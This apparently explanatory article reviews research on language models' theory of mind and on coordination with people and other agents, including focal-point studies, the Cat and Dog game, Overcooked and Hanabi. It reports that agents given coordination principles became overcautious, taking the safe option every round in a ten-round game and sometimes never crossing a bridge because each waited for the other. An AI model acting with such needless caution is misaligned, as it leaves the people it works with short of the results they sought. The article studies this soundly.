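The kind of mind that people attribute to an AI may also matter. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feelings took it slightly less often. The companion video raised both kinds of rating, so the two effects might have cancelled out. The ChatGPT study was correlational, though, and people may credit an AI with intelligence because its advice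 has helped them.

### Story tests and tests of action

In the best-known test of theory of mind for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket understands that she holds a false belief. The test is useful because children who pass it tend to have related abilities that it doesn't measure. Language models learn from text that may include the same story and many variations on it, so a correct answer from a model is weaker evidence that it has those other abilities.

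*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that human-like answers can mislead researchers who use models to simulate people. They may expect the resemblance to extend to related tasks, as it would for a person, but small changes can break it. Yin and colleagues make a similar criticism of theory-of-mind tests, which mostly ask about beliefs in fixed stories about other people. In the tests they cite, GPT-4 did well on questions about mental states but got only about 15% right when it had to judge the behaviour that followed from them.

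*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is answering questions about beliefs, from functional theory of mind, which is using beliefs to act. Its 300 tasks are set in a simulated house, and nearly all are for two or three agents. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only its partner can reach the cabinet. To succeed, the first agent has to realise what its partner doesn't know and tell it in time.

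The researchers first ran each task with all the private information revealed to everyone, and discarded any that the agents still failed. Failures in the main test are therefore unlikely to have come from trouble moving around or handling objects. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agents what their partners knew. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model completed the task, followed by the percentage in which it passed the questions.

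| Model | Standard tasks (completed / questions) | Hard tasks (completed / questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 / 27.5 | 6.7 / 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 / 27.5 | 4.2 / 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 / 17.5 | 3.3 / 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 / 34.2 | 5.0 / 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 / 5.0 | 5.8 / 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 / 21.7 | 3.3 / 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 36.7 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three of its runs, while the models passed the questions 45% of the time on average. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it uses a stricter measure for the tasks than for the questions. The average success rates were 5% for the hard tasks and 45% for the questions, and the rates for succeeding in all three runs were 0% and 16%.

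On the standard tasks, the models showed no gap on average, completing 19% and passing the questions on 19%. The hard tasks came from a generator that worked mainly from examples leading models had failed to complete, so it's not surprising that models also did badly at completing the new ones. Three of the models had incomplete runs, which counted as failures, and stronger models have come out since May 2026.

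The results are still good evidence that the two scores measure different things. Gemini-Pro did much better on the questions in the hard tasks than in the standard ones, but it completed far fewer of the hard tasks. Anyone predicting its teamwork from its answers would have expected an improvement.

Juneja and colleagues also examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent named the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object in the wrong one and used up their messages. In another, the only agent that knew which table to use sent its first message to a partner it couldn't reach, then sent the other partner something irrelevant. A person who works with such an agent may ask whether a colleague knows about a change, get the right answer, and assume that the agent will pass the news on, so the colleague may never hear about it.

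### When treating an AI as having beliefs works

There is nevertheless a good case for treating an AI as if it had a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a complex system will do: from its mechanism (the physical stance), from what it is for (the design stance), or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will act rationally on them (the intentional stance). In Dennett's example, supposing that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen is a far more practical way to predict its move than tracing its code. The intentional stance is justified if it predicts well, and using it implies nothing about what the program really is.

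A new user may have no better way to predict an AI's behaviour than to draw on what they know about people. Nobody can predict a language model's next sentence by following its calculations, and knowing that it is meant to be helpful isn't enough to predict most of its choices. Dreyfuss and Raux accept that relying on knowledge of people can be sensible when information is limited.

The stance also works well for some purposes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a belief from some of a model's responses, such as its estimates of probability, and used it to predict others, such as its decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate for types of instruction and subjects not used in the inference. They accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the models' responses.

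But the intentional stance assumes much less than anthropomorphism. A player can suppose that a chess program wants to protect its queen without expecting it to get tired or remember last week's game. The stance requires only that the system's behaviour reasonably match the beliefs and goals attributed to it. Human limits, memory and patterns of skill are extra assumptions, and they cause most of the errors described above. The failures in EnactToM are a bigger problem for Dennett's view, because there the stance itself made the wrong prediction. An agent that knew the right cabinet and wanted the team to succeed should have told its partner in time.

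Treating an AI as having beliefs helps a partner predict its choices when those choices follow consistently from information and goals the partner can identify, and when the partner has seen this on similar tasks. Chess meets both conditions, because the board is visible, the goal never changes and the program's play is easy to observe. The approach fails when the prediction depends on a human trait that the AI lacks, or on the AI using knowledge that it can report but doesn't act on. A person needs more evidence before relying on a prediction when an error would do more harm.

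An AI can meet these conditions without resembling a person. Anthis and colleagues point out that calculators are nothing like people, yet everyone knows what to expect of them. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, suggest that developers perhaps shouldn't aim to give AI human-like social intelligence at all, partly because avoiding it might reduce anthropomorphic bias. That would make early encounters harder for users who can rely only on their knowledge of people, but it might spare them some false expectations later.

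Users also need feedback to correct a poor first guess, and some coordination problems don't provide it in time. If a person and an AI must choose once, without communicating, each can only guess what will stand out to the other, and different things may stand out to a language model than to a person.

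## Coordinating without a shared convention

Suppose two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and win a prize only if they name the same one. If they chose at random, they would win 1% of the time. In practice people often win, because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. If everyone picked one of these three at random, a third of all pairs would match. Matching on one of these focal points wins the same prize as matching on any other number, but each player can expect them to stand out to the other.

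The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in 1960 and illustrated them with informal experiments. He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if they couldn't arrange it beforehand, and the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. He also asked groups of three to write the letters A, B and C in the same order. Three random orders would match once in 36 attempts, but enough people wrote "ABC" that three chosen at random would all have written it about 55% of the time. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, later ran similar experiments under controlled conditions, with money at stake.

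The depth of a player's reasoning matters less here than in the lane problem. If an order-0 player takes whatever stands out, an order-1 player who wants to match takes the same option, and so do players of every higher order. But this works only if the players are right about what stands out to each other.

To measure how well a group agrees, researchers use the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen members picked the same option. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

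CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose ten players choose among four options and split 6, 2, 1 and 1. The index is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1 + 0 + 0) / (10 × 9) = 32/90, or 0.36. Agreement is easier when there are fewer options, so researchers often multiply the index by the number of options, which gives 1.42 here. On this normalised scale, random choice scores 1 on average, and perfect agreement scores the number of options, which is 4 in this example.

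### What stands out to a language model

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used this index to compare more than 20 language models with people. The human data came from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 multiple-choice questions in each city. People answered under three instructions: pick any option, guess what somebody else picked, or coordinate with a partner by choosing the same option. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in varying order. The table shows average normalised scores for two of the instructions.

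| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from one family agreed with each other at least about as often as people did, but they agreed almost as much when they weren't asked to. Changing the instruction from "pick" to "coordinate" raised the human score by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but raised the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29. Much of the models' agreement seems to come from giving similar answers whatever the instruction. That helps similar models match each other, but is weak evidence that they can predict a partner. When Aharon and colleagues pooled answers from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, the models still did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but people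 did clearly better in Nottingham.

The largest gaps between people and models came from three Nottingham questions with five options each. When choosing a time of the week, people who wanted to match overwhelmingly said Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. From a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida. The models mostly took whichever option came first, often assuming that another language model would do the same, which fails when the two models see the list in different orders. From a list of prizes, people chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71.

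These answers don't necessarily mean that the models misjudged people, because the prompt said that their partner was another language model. But some of their choices would have been odd with any partner. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who had to guess somebody else's choice mostly said 2000, but many models said 1979 because it is the only prime.

When Aharon and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of two GPT-oss models, their scores stayed flat or fell. The larger model often reasoned at length and then picked the first option anyway. Reasoning may even hurt in such games, because a player who thinks longer finds more ways in which an option is special, including some that the partner never considers.

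Changing the prompt had a greater effect. The "culture" version of the coordination task told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a human from the same city, and that it should choose what both would like. The score on the time-of-week question rose to 4.74, as nearly every answer became Saturday night. Across all the Nottingham questions, the Llama models' score rose from 2.50 to 2.66 and the Qwen models' from 2.14 to 2.31, and the pooled models matched or outscored people. Since this prompt also replaced the AI partner with a human one, cultural knowledge may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also failed on the Florida question, and it sometimes led GPT-oss-120B to choose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

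With a different prompt, which advised choosing the option most unlike the others, the models almost always answered the Florida question with Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. They scored 2.86, against 2.88 for people. By this measure they coordinated about as well as people, but a model that chooses Ontario will still fail to coordinate with a person who chooses Florida.

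Aharon and colleagues estimated how well people and GPT-oss-120B would work together by mixing people's recorded answers with the model's. On the coordination task, the mixture scored 0.54 lower than people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. The culture prompt cut these losses to 0.09 and 0.49. Some pairs in the mixture are two people or two models, so the loss for pairs of one person and one model was probably larger.

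The same model did well with people when the focal point depended on distance. In a game called the Bargaining Table, two players separately assign each disk on a board to one player or the other. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. An obvious solution is to give each disk to the nearer player. When Aharon and colleagues combined GPT-oss-120B's choices with those recorded from students, the two sides earned about 61 points between them, compared with 51 for two students. The model had settled on something close to the nearer-player solution, which students could also see. This didn't take sophisticated play, since a fixed rule of assigning each disk to the nearer player earned 66 from the same seat.

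All of these models are now well behind the best, so the results are better evidence of which kinds of cue people and models share than of how often today's systems would match a person.

### The Cat and Dog game

Some coordination problems have no focal point that both sides can rely on. These are especially hard in zero-shot coordination, where the agents have never trained together. Their developers may agree in advance on a general training method, but not on how to play the particular game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on nine such problems, including a very small one called Cat and Dog.

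Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to name it. Alice moves first and has these options:

| Alice's move | What Bob sees | Team's points |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the game | Nothing | 1 |
| Remove the wall, at a cost of 5 | The animal | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Turn a light on, or leave it off | Only the light | 10 if he guesses right, −10 if wrong |

Bob can also refuse to guess, which earns 0.5. Using the light carries no penalty, and Bob could learn everything he needs to know from it, but only if he and Alice agree on what it means. "On means cat" and "on means dog" would work equally well, and Alice and Bob have had no chance to choose between them.

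Let q be the probability that Bob reads the signal as Alice intended. If he guesses, signalling earns

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

on average. This is more than the 5 points for removing the wall only if q is above 75%. With no reason to favour either meaning, q is 50% and the signal is worth nothing, so Alice should remove the wall. Bob's position is different. Once Alice has sent a signal, guessing beats refusing whenever q is above 52.5%, so a Bob who is only slightly confident will still take the risk.

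Agents trained by self-play learn a private convention about what the light means, which may fail with a separately trained partner. Researchers have developed training methods to prevent this.

During training, other-play randomly relabels things that are equivalent under the rules of the game. If it swaps the meaning of on and off for one player in half the games, any convention about the light earns 10 half the time and −10 the other half, so the agents learn to remove the wall instead. The developers must know in advance which features are interchangeable, which is easy with one light bulb but hard in a complicated game.

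Off-belief learning changes how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. Bob learns to treat the light as if Alice had chosen it at random, so he infers nothing about the animal from it and refuses to guess. Alice learns that a signal will earn only 0.5, so she removes the wall. Developers can repeat the process, with each new level interpreting past moves as if the level before had made them. This resembles orders of reasoning, except that training fixes what the lowest level does. The method needs a lot of computation because it simulates many games that never took place.

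### Opposite conventions that both seemed natural

Hayler and colleagues gave language models the rules of Cat and Dog and told them to aim for a high score with independent partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that neither meaning was inherently preferable, but that turning the light on would usually mean the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the "natural convention" was for light to mean dog, and the team lost 10 points. In its written reasoning, each model assumed that its partner would interpret the light the same way it did.

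GPT-5.2, one of the more careful models, removed the wall in about 75% of cases when it played Alice. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy of itself, it did so in only about 5%. Using the light more often with a copy can make sense, since a copy is the partner most likely to share a convention. But GPT-5.2 then turned the light on nearly always, whichever animal it saw. If the light is always on, it gives Bob no information, so he would guess right only half the time and the team would average 0 instead of 5.

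Other irrelevant details also changed the models' choices. Calling the signals "red" and "blue" instead of "on" and "off" made the GPT models remove the wall more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it less often. With the original wording, these two had almost always made the best choice, outperforming much larger models. So more capable models were not reliably better, and newer ones also gave mixed results. The table shows how often three of them removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort.

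| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2 at every level. Two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, scored lower with high reasoning effort than with low. With more effort, these models were more likely to invent a shared convention and assume their partner would follow it.

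Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play both roles. In Cat and Dog, these programs averaged 9.75 points when playing with themselves and −0.51 when playing with programs written by other models. Many programs listed "cat" and "light on" first and matched the two. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so they matched cat with off. Using alphabetical order can also lead to mismatches, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

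But labels can also be useful. In a small card game with two conventions worth 10 points each and a safe choice worth 8, programs written by different models averaged 9.5 points when playing together because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. Agents trained by methods that ignore labels would take the safe choice. These methods keep agents from relying on false focal points, but also prevent them from using real ones.

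A model therefore has to judge whether a cue is strong enough to rely on, and the models did this inconsistently. In another game, programs had to meet at either a lever that paid slightly more than the others or one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid more, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Both levers are reasonable focal points, but a team gets nothing if its members choose different ones.

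### Agreeing on principles instead of conventions

Developers can't agree in advance on what every signal in every game will mean, but they might agree on some general rules. Hayler and colleagues propose a short text of shared principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, for developers to include in their agents' instructions. In the version they wrote by hand, they tell an agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. To identify such actions, the agent checks whether a different convention would have worked equally well, and whether the two players could have swapped roles.

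With the principles, the models solved Cat and Dog. Without them, average scores ranged from −1 to 7 when Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played in every combination. With them, every combination scored exactly 5. Each combination played only five games, but the scores did not vary. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games worked much less well. The principles reduced the rate of serious failures in six of the nine problems for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, each playing with a copy of itself.

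But the principles also made agents too cautious in a ten-round version of the game, where players can learn from experience. If Alice signals in the first round and Bob guesses, they learn from the outcome whether he understood her and can use the light correctly from then on. A pair that does this scores 100 if the first guess is right and 80 if it is wrong, for an average of 90. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With them, both took the safe 5 points every round and scored 50.

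The agents had followed the rule too literally. A convention that is arbitrary in the first round is no longer arbitrary once both players have seen it work. Hayler and colleagues prefer excessive caution to conventions that fail badly, which makes sense when a wrong guess does serious harm. In the ten-round game, though, caution lowered the two models' scores by 46 and 33 points on average.

They also used an automated search to produce a shorter version, which instructs agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several plausible interpretations by the partner. This version raised Grok 4.1 Fast's scores further, but they don't present it as a finished solution.

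Shared principles are themselves a more general kind of convention. They require competing developers to adopt the same text, and a human partner will not have read it. This matters little in Cat and Dog, where anyone can name an animal once the wall is gone. It would matter more where one side has to go first to cooperate. In another of the games, two agents had to cross a bridge that collapses if both stand on it for too long. Some pairs given the principles never crossed, because each agent waited for the other.

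### Agents that write a policy and test it

Later the same month, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, reported much better results with newer models. They gave each model a standard set of programming tools, the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that would play it. The model could test its program only with copies of that program, but was instructed to make it play well with programs that other runs had produced independently. Each run started from scratch with differently worded instructions. The finished program then played without help from the model.

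One of the games was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game in which the cooks see only part of the kitchen and may not both know the recipe. Delivering the wrong soup loses points, so scores can be negative. Another was Yokai, a cooperative card game in which players must work out what their partner knows. Each cell of the table gives the self-play score, followed by the cross-play score with other runs of the same method.

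| Method | Overcooked V2, recipe shown by cooking | Overcooked V2, convention formed during play | Yokai, nine cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 / 36 | 194 / −30 | 7.5 / 1.6 |
| Other-play | 149 / 47 | 175 / −11 | 6.6 / 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 / 174 | 214 / 202 | 4.9 / 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 214 / 177 | 7.5 / 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 231 / 218 | 7.0 / 7.0 |

Coding agents had the best cross-play scores in all six Overcooked V2 kitchens and all three versions of Yokai. Their programs also worked well with those written by other models, and GPT-6 Astra paired with Claude Fable 5.1 generally did best. In the kitchens where cooks have to settle on a convention during play, some programs signalled a plan, detected when the partner did something else, and changed their approach. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote several alternative partners to test its program against,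 a small-scale version of training with a varied population of partners.

The models might have memorized these games during training. To check, Chirra and colleagues asked them about the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens and Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, but both wrote programs that beat the earlier methods. The researchers also designed two new kitchens. In one, self-play agents scored 90 when paired with themselves and 31 when paired with each other, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 and 66. Memorized solutions can't explain that result, but copies of one model share much general knowledge, which probably helps their programs coordinate.

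A difference in model generation doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 appear in both. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 11% of Cat and Dog games at high effort, yet it wrote programs that cooperated well in Overcooked V2. In Cat and Dog, a model has one move and can't find out what its partner thinks, while in the longer games a program can watch its partner and recover from a misunderstanding.

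Testing and revising the programs also helped. Chirra and colleagues had three models write programs in a single step, as in the earlier study, and compared these with the revised ones. The revised programs had higher cross-play scores in 25 of 30 comparisons. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 5.1 to 6.5 in the version of Yokai where players can forget cards. But even its single-step programs beat the strongest earlier training method in nine of ten settings, so much of the progress comes from the model's own ability. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 on Cat and Dog, so they might make the same mistake as GPT-5.2.

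The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise the self-play score instead, the more capable models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. More capable models are also better at inventing private conventions, so a developer who wants an agent to work with unfamiliar partners should say so in its instructions.

### Hanabi and human conventions

In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. They work together to play cards of five colours in the right order, for up to 25 points, and may share information only through a limited number of hints. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models choose every move directly. The best averaged about 15 points, while expert humans score more than 20. The models' scores are slightly inflated because teams that ran out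 of lives kept their points, whereas they get zero in the stricter version that Chirra and colleagues used.

Regular Hanabi players often agree on conventions before they start. Under one popular set, the H-group conventions, a player normally discards the oldest card that nobody has hinted about. A partner can then see when an important card is at risk of being discarded and use a hint to save it. Players who know these rules can cooperate without having met, although this is not zero-shot coordination in the strict sense.

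Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a written description of the basic H-group conventions and tested the agents' programs with two kinds of substitute for human players. The first were bots from the AH2AC2 benchmark, trained on more than 147,000 human games. The second was Will-Hanabi, a bot from the Hanabi community that follows the H-group conventions.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With bots trained on human games | With the H-group bot |
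|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid (GPT-6 Astra), conventions given | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The first row shows that a high cross-play score does not guarantee good coordination with people. The agents worked almost perfectly with others trained by the same method, but scored 4.4 with a bot that follows rules many people use. Their shared training method had taught them to play in similar ways, which were quite different from how people play.

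The written conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the H-group bot from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. They lowered the model's score with the bots trained on human games by about one point, perhaps because the players in those games followed somewhat different rules. Human Hanabi players evidently don't all use the same conventions, so an agent would benefit from finding out which ones its partner uses.

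The hybrid in the last row combines a program with a neural network. The program is good at following written rules, but struggles to keep track of a long history of hints. A network can learn to do that through a huge amount of self-play, but has no way to read the rules. Chirra and colleagues therefore trained a network by self-play and added a penalty for departing from the program's choices:

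L = L_self-play + λ × (−log π(a_code))

Here π(a_code) is the probability the network gives to the move the program would make, and λ, set to 0.2, controls how much imitation counts. The program steers the network towards human conventions, and self-play teaches it to use them well. The hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra scored highest with both kinds of bot, and it scored higher with the H-group bot than that bot does with a copy of itself.

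No people took part in any of these games. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans. The H-group bot never forgets a hint or loses confidence in a partner after a strange move. The bots trained on human games are closer to real players, but they can still go wrong as Carroll and colleagues' imitation cooks did, particularly when an AI partner does something the recorded players never did. A live partner might also abandon the conventions if the AI seemed not to follow them. Two coding agents scored 6.5 and 6.9 in the forgetful version of Yokai, against a human score of 5.7, but even that human score comes from people playing with each other.

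## Whether modelling the partner improves joint work

Partners who share a convention have less need to predict each other. When partners don't share one, experiments have had mixed results in direct tests of whether a better partner model makes a better team.

### Theory of mind in a busy kitchen

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes an early test with people, in which a person and an LLM agent make burgers in a shared kitchen. The three kinds of burger have ingredients in common, so a cook who sees their partner pick up bread can't tell which burger it is for. Orders expire, and beef left too long in the pan catches fire. The pair earns 15 to 25 points for each burger and loses 10 for a missed order or a wrong burger.

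The agent ran on GPT-4o mini. A language model is too slow to choose every step, so the agent followed a set of rules that the model adjusted during the game. Only one of the agent's two versions had a theory-of-mind module. Every 75 time steps in a 500-step game, the model in that version read the record so far and wrote a short description of the person's habits and how the agent should adapt to them. For example, a description might include that the person started with the most urgent orders.

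Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people and kept the data from 68. Each person played three games with each version, without knowing which one had the module. The researchers also randomly assigned people to four groups that differed in who could send messages. The table shows the average of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | Without theory of mind | With theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
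| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Giving the agent a theory-of-mind module made no significant difference to the score in any group. However, people agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me" after playing with the version that had the module, by about a third of a standard deviation. Most said they judged this by whether the agent's actions complemented their own work instead of repeating it.

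The module may have helped with a simpler partner. When the researchers paired the agent with a program that followed fixed rules, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. They call this a significant improvement, but each average comes from ten games and the standard error of the difference is about 12.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If the improvement is real, people may have hidden it by adapting to the agent, which the fixed program couldn't do.

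Teams scored lowest when both partners could send messages and highest when neither could. They also missed more orders, made more wrong burgers and had more fires when both could send messages than when only the person could. Each group had only 16 to 18 people, so some of the difference may be due to chance. But participants gave a plausible explanation, saying they had no attention to spare. To send a message, they had to stop cooking and click a button with the mouse, and most sent fewer than one per game. Most of those who received messages said they found it hard to pay attention to them and watched what the agent did instead.

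Suppose a message takes one cook 3 seconds to send and the other 2 seconds to read, and prevents them from making the same burger twice, which would waste 10 seconds. The message is worth sending only if the chance of this mistake is above 50%. In a kitchen where each cook can see what the other is carrying, the chance may well be lower. Some messages did help, since people said they skipped jobs that the agent announced it was doing. Other people complained that the agent's words didn't match its actions.

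### Seeing, sharing and predicting

The theory-of-mind module both summarised what the person had done and suggested what to do about it, so the experiment can't show which kind of information about a partner is useful. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds separately. Two agents that can't talk to each other do chores in a simulated house, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. One plays a robot and the other a human, but the same language model controls both.

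The researchers ran four models through 1,000 tasks with every combination of three options. One option let each agent see what its partner was visibly doing, such as walking down the hallway, whenever the two were in the same room. When the agents met, another option let them pool what they knew about where objects were. The third instructed each agent to name its partner's next action before choosing its own. The first number in each cell is the percentage of tasks completed without the instruction to predict, and the second is the percentage with it.

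| Information shared | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 / 55.0 | 76.0 / 72.9 | 80.4 / 76.0 | 82.3 / 75.2 |
| Object locations | 54.3 / 56.2 | 76.9 / 72.1 | 79.9 / 75.8 | 82.2 / 75.6 |
| Partner's activity | 58.8 / 56.6 | 76.2 / 72.5 | 81.2 / 79.1 | 83.6 / 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 / 57.2 | 77.5 / 72.8 | 81.1 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 80.0 |

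Sharing information made little difference to how many tasks the three stronger models completed, but it reduced the work involved. Information about the partner's activity cut unnecessary rearranging from 44% to 33% of Gemini's actions and from 38% to 28% of DeepSeek's. Pooling object locations shortened tasks by about a quarter for both. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse when it received only object locations. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that it detected objects in new places but couldn't infer that its partner had moved them.

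Telling agents to predict their partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2 and 7 points. The one increase was small enough to be chance. Szlatincsán and colleagues think the agents committed too early. An agent that expects its partner to fetch the plates may treat that job as done and move on, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody fetches them. Consistent with this, unnecessary rearranging fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so the agents don't seem to have been duplicating each other's work more often. But the researchers didn't test this explanation directly, and the instruction to predict also came with a longer prompt, which may have contributed to the lower success rate.

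The predictions were also poor. Llama 3.1 70B did best when given both kinds of shared information. It named the right type of action, such as walking or picking something up, about 56% of the time, counting answers that named what the partner was already doing. When only the next action counted, accuracy fell to about 35%. By comparison, the agent in the earlier example of helping a cook with onions or dishes had to be more than 75% sure before it acted.

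More accurate predictions might do less harm. As the DeepSeek robot's accuracy rose from 28% with no shared information to 49% with both kinds of information, the drop in success caused by predicting shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. The Llama models did not show this pattern across these conditions. When the researchers gave the two Llama models complete knowledge of the house, predicting still lowered success in all four comparisons, though by less than 2 points for the larger model.

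Instructing models to mention their partner every time they planned didn't help either. Mentions rose to between 55% and 100% of planning steps, but success fell. Without the instruction, the models that mentioned their partner most in their reasoning also completed the most tasks. These stronger models may have mentioned their partner when it mattered, which the instruction can't reproduce.

The "human" in these experiments was another language model. A real person might be harder to predict than a copy of the agent, or might notice the forgotten plates and fetch them, which would hide the agent's mistake. All four models are also well behind the best current ones. Still, it seems sensible for household robots to treat a prediction as a guess and confirm it by observation before acting on it, as the researchers advise.

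### People who consider what the AI knows

A person's model of the AI may matter more than the AI's model of the person. Riedl and Weidmann examined this in the study of 667 people mentioned earlier, using 396 multiple-choice questions. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with an AI model. People working alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama-3.1-8B only 39%, but the 32-point gap shrank to about six once each model had a human partner. Working with the AI helped people even on questions it couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

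To measure theory of mind, the researchers had language models score people's messages for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew and could do. Someone who describes a diagram because the AI can't see it would presumably score higher than someone who just pastes in the question. People with higher scores did better when working with the AI, but not detectably better when working alone. The same person also tended to get better responses on questions where their messages showed more perspective-taking than usual. A fixed trait, such as general experience with chatbots, can't explain this variation within one person.

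The relationship between theory of mind and skill at working with AI is fairly weak. Riedl and Weidmann estimated how good each person was at working with AI, beyond what their solo ability would predict. This skill had a correlation of 0.22 with theory of mind, so theory of mind accounts for about 5% of the variation. The main analysis gave only borderline evidence that theory of mind matters more when people work with an AI than when they work alone, although a narrower measure of theory of mind showed a clearer difference. The theory of mind scores are also uncertain. The language models that produced them agreed closely with each other, but people who rated a sample of 120 conversations agreed poorly.

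It is also unclear whether thinking about what the AI knows causes better answers. The researchers took their scores from the same messages that the AI was answering, and a clear message gets a better answer whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knows. They controlled for message length and readability, among other things, but accept that this can't settle the question. An experiment could do so by teaching some people to consider what the AI knows and comparing them with people given equally long training in something else. It would also need newer models and more open-ended work than multiple-choice questions.

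Being able to reply to the AI may be part of what helps. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received advice from an AI they couldn't reply to. On every question where the advice was wrong, those who received it did worse than those who worked alone. The tasks and the AI were different, so this is only suggestive, but people who can't ask follow-up questions have fewer ways to discover that their partner is mistaken.

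### When both sides adapt at once

Even an accurate partner model can go out of date because the partner may be adapting too, as when the two cooks described earlier kept switching jobs at the same time.

Suppose two cooks have started different salads and must end up making the same one. Each switches to the other's salad with probability s. They succeed if exactly one of them switches, which has a probability of

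2s(1 − s)

If two cooks are equally likely to switch and decide independently, the chance that exactly one of them switches is never more than 50%, and it is zero if both always switch. If one cook always stays put and the other always switches, they succeed every time. Two equally adaptable partners can therefore do worse than a stubborn partner paired with a flexible one.

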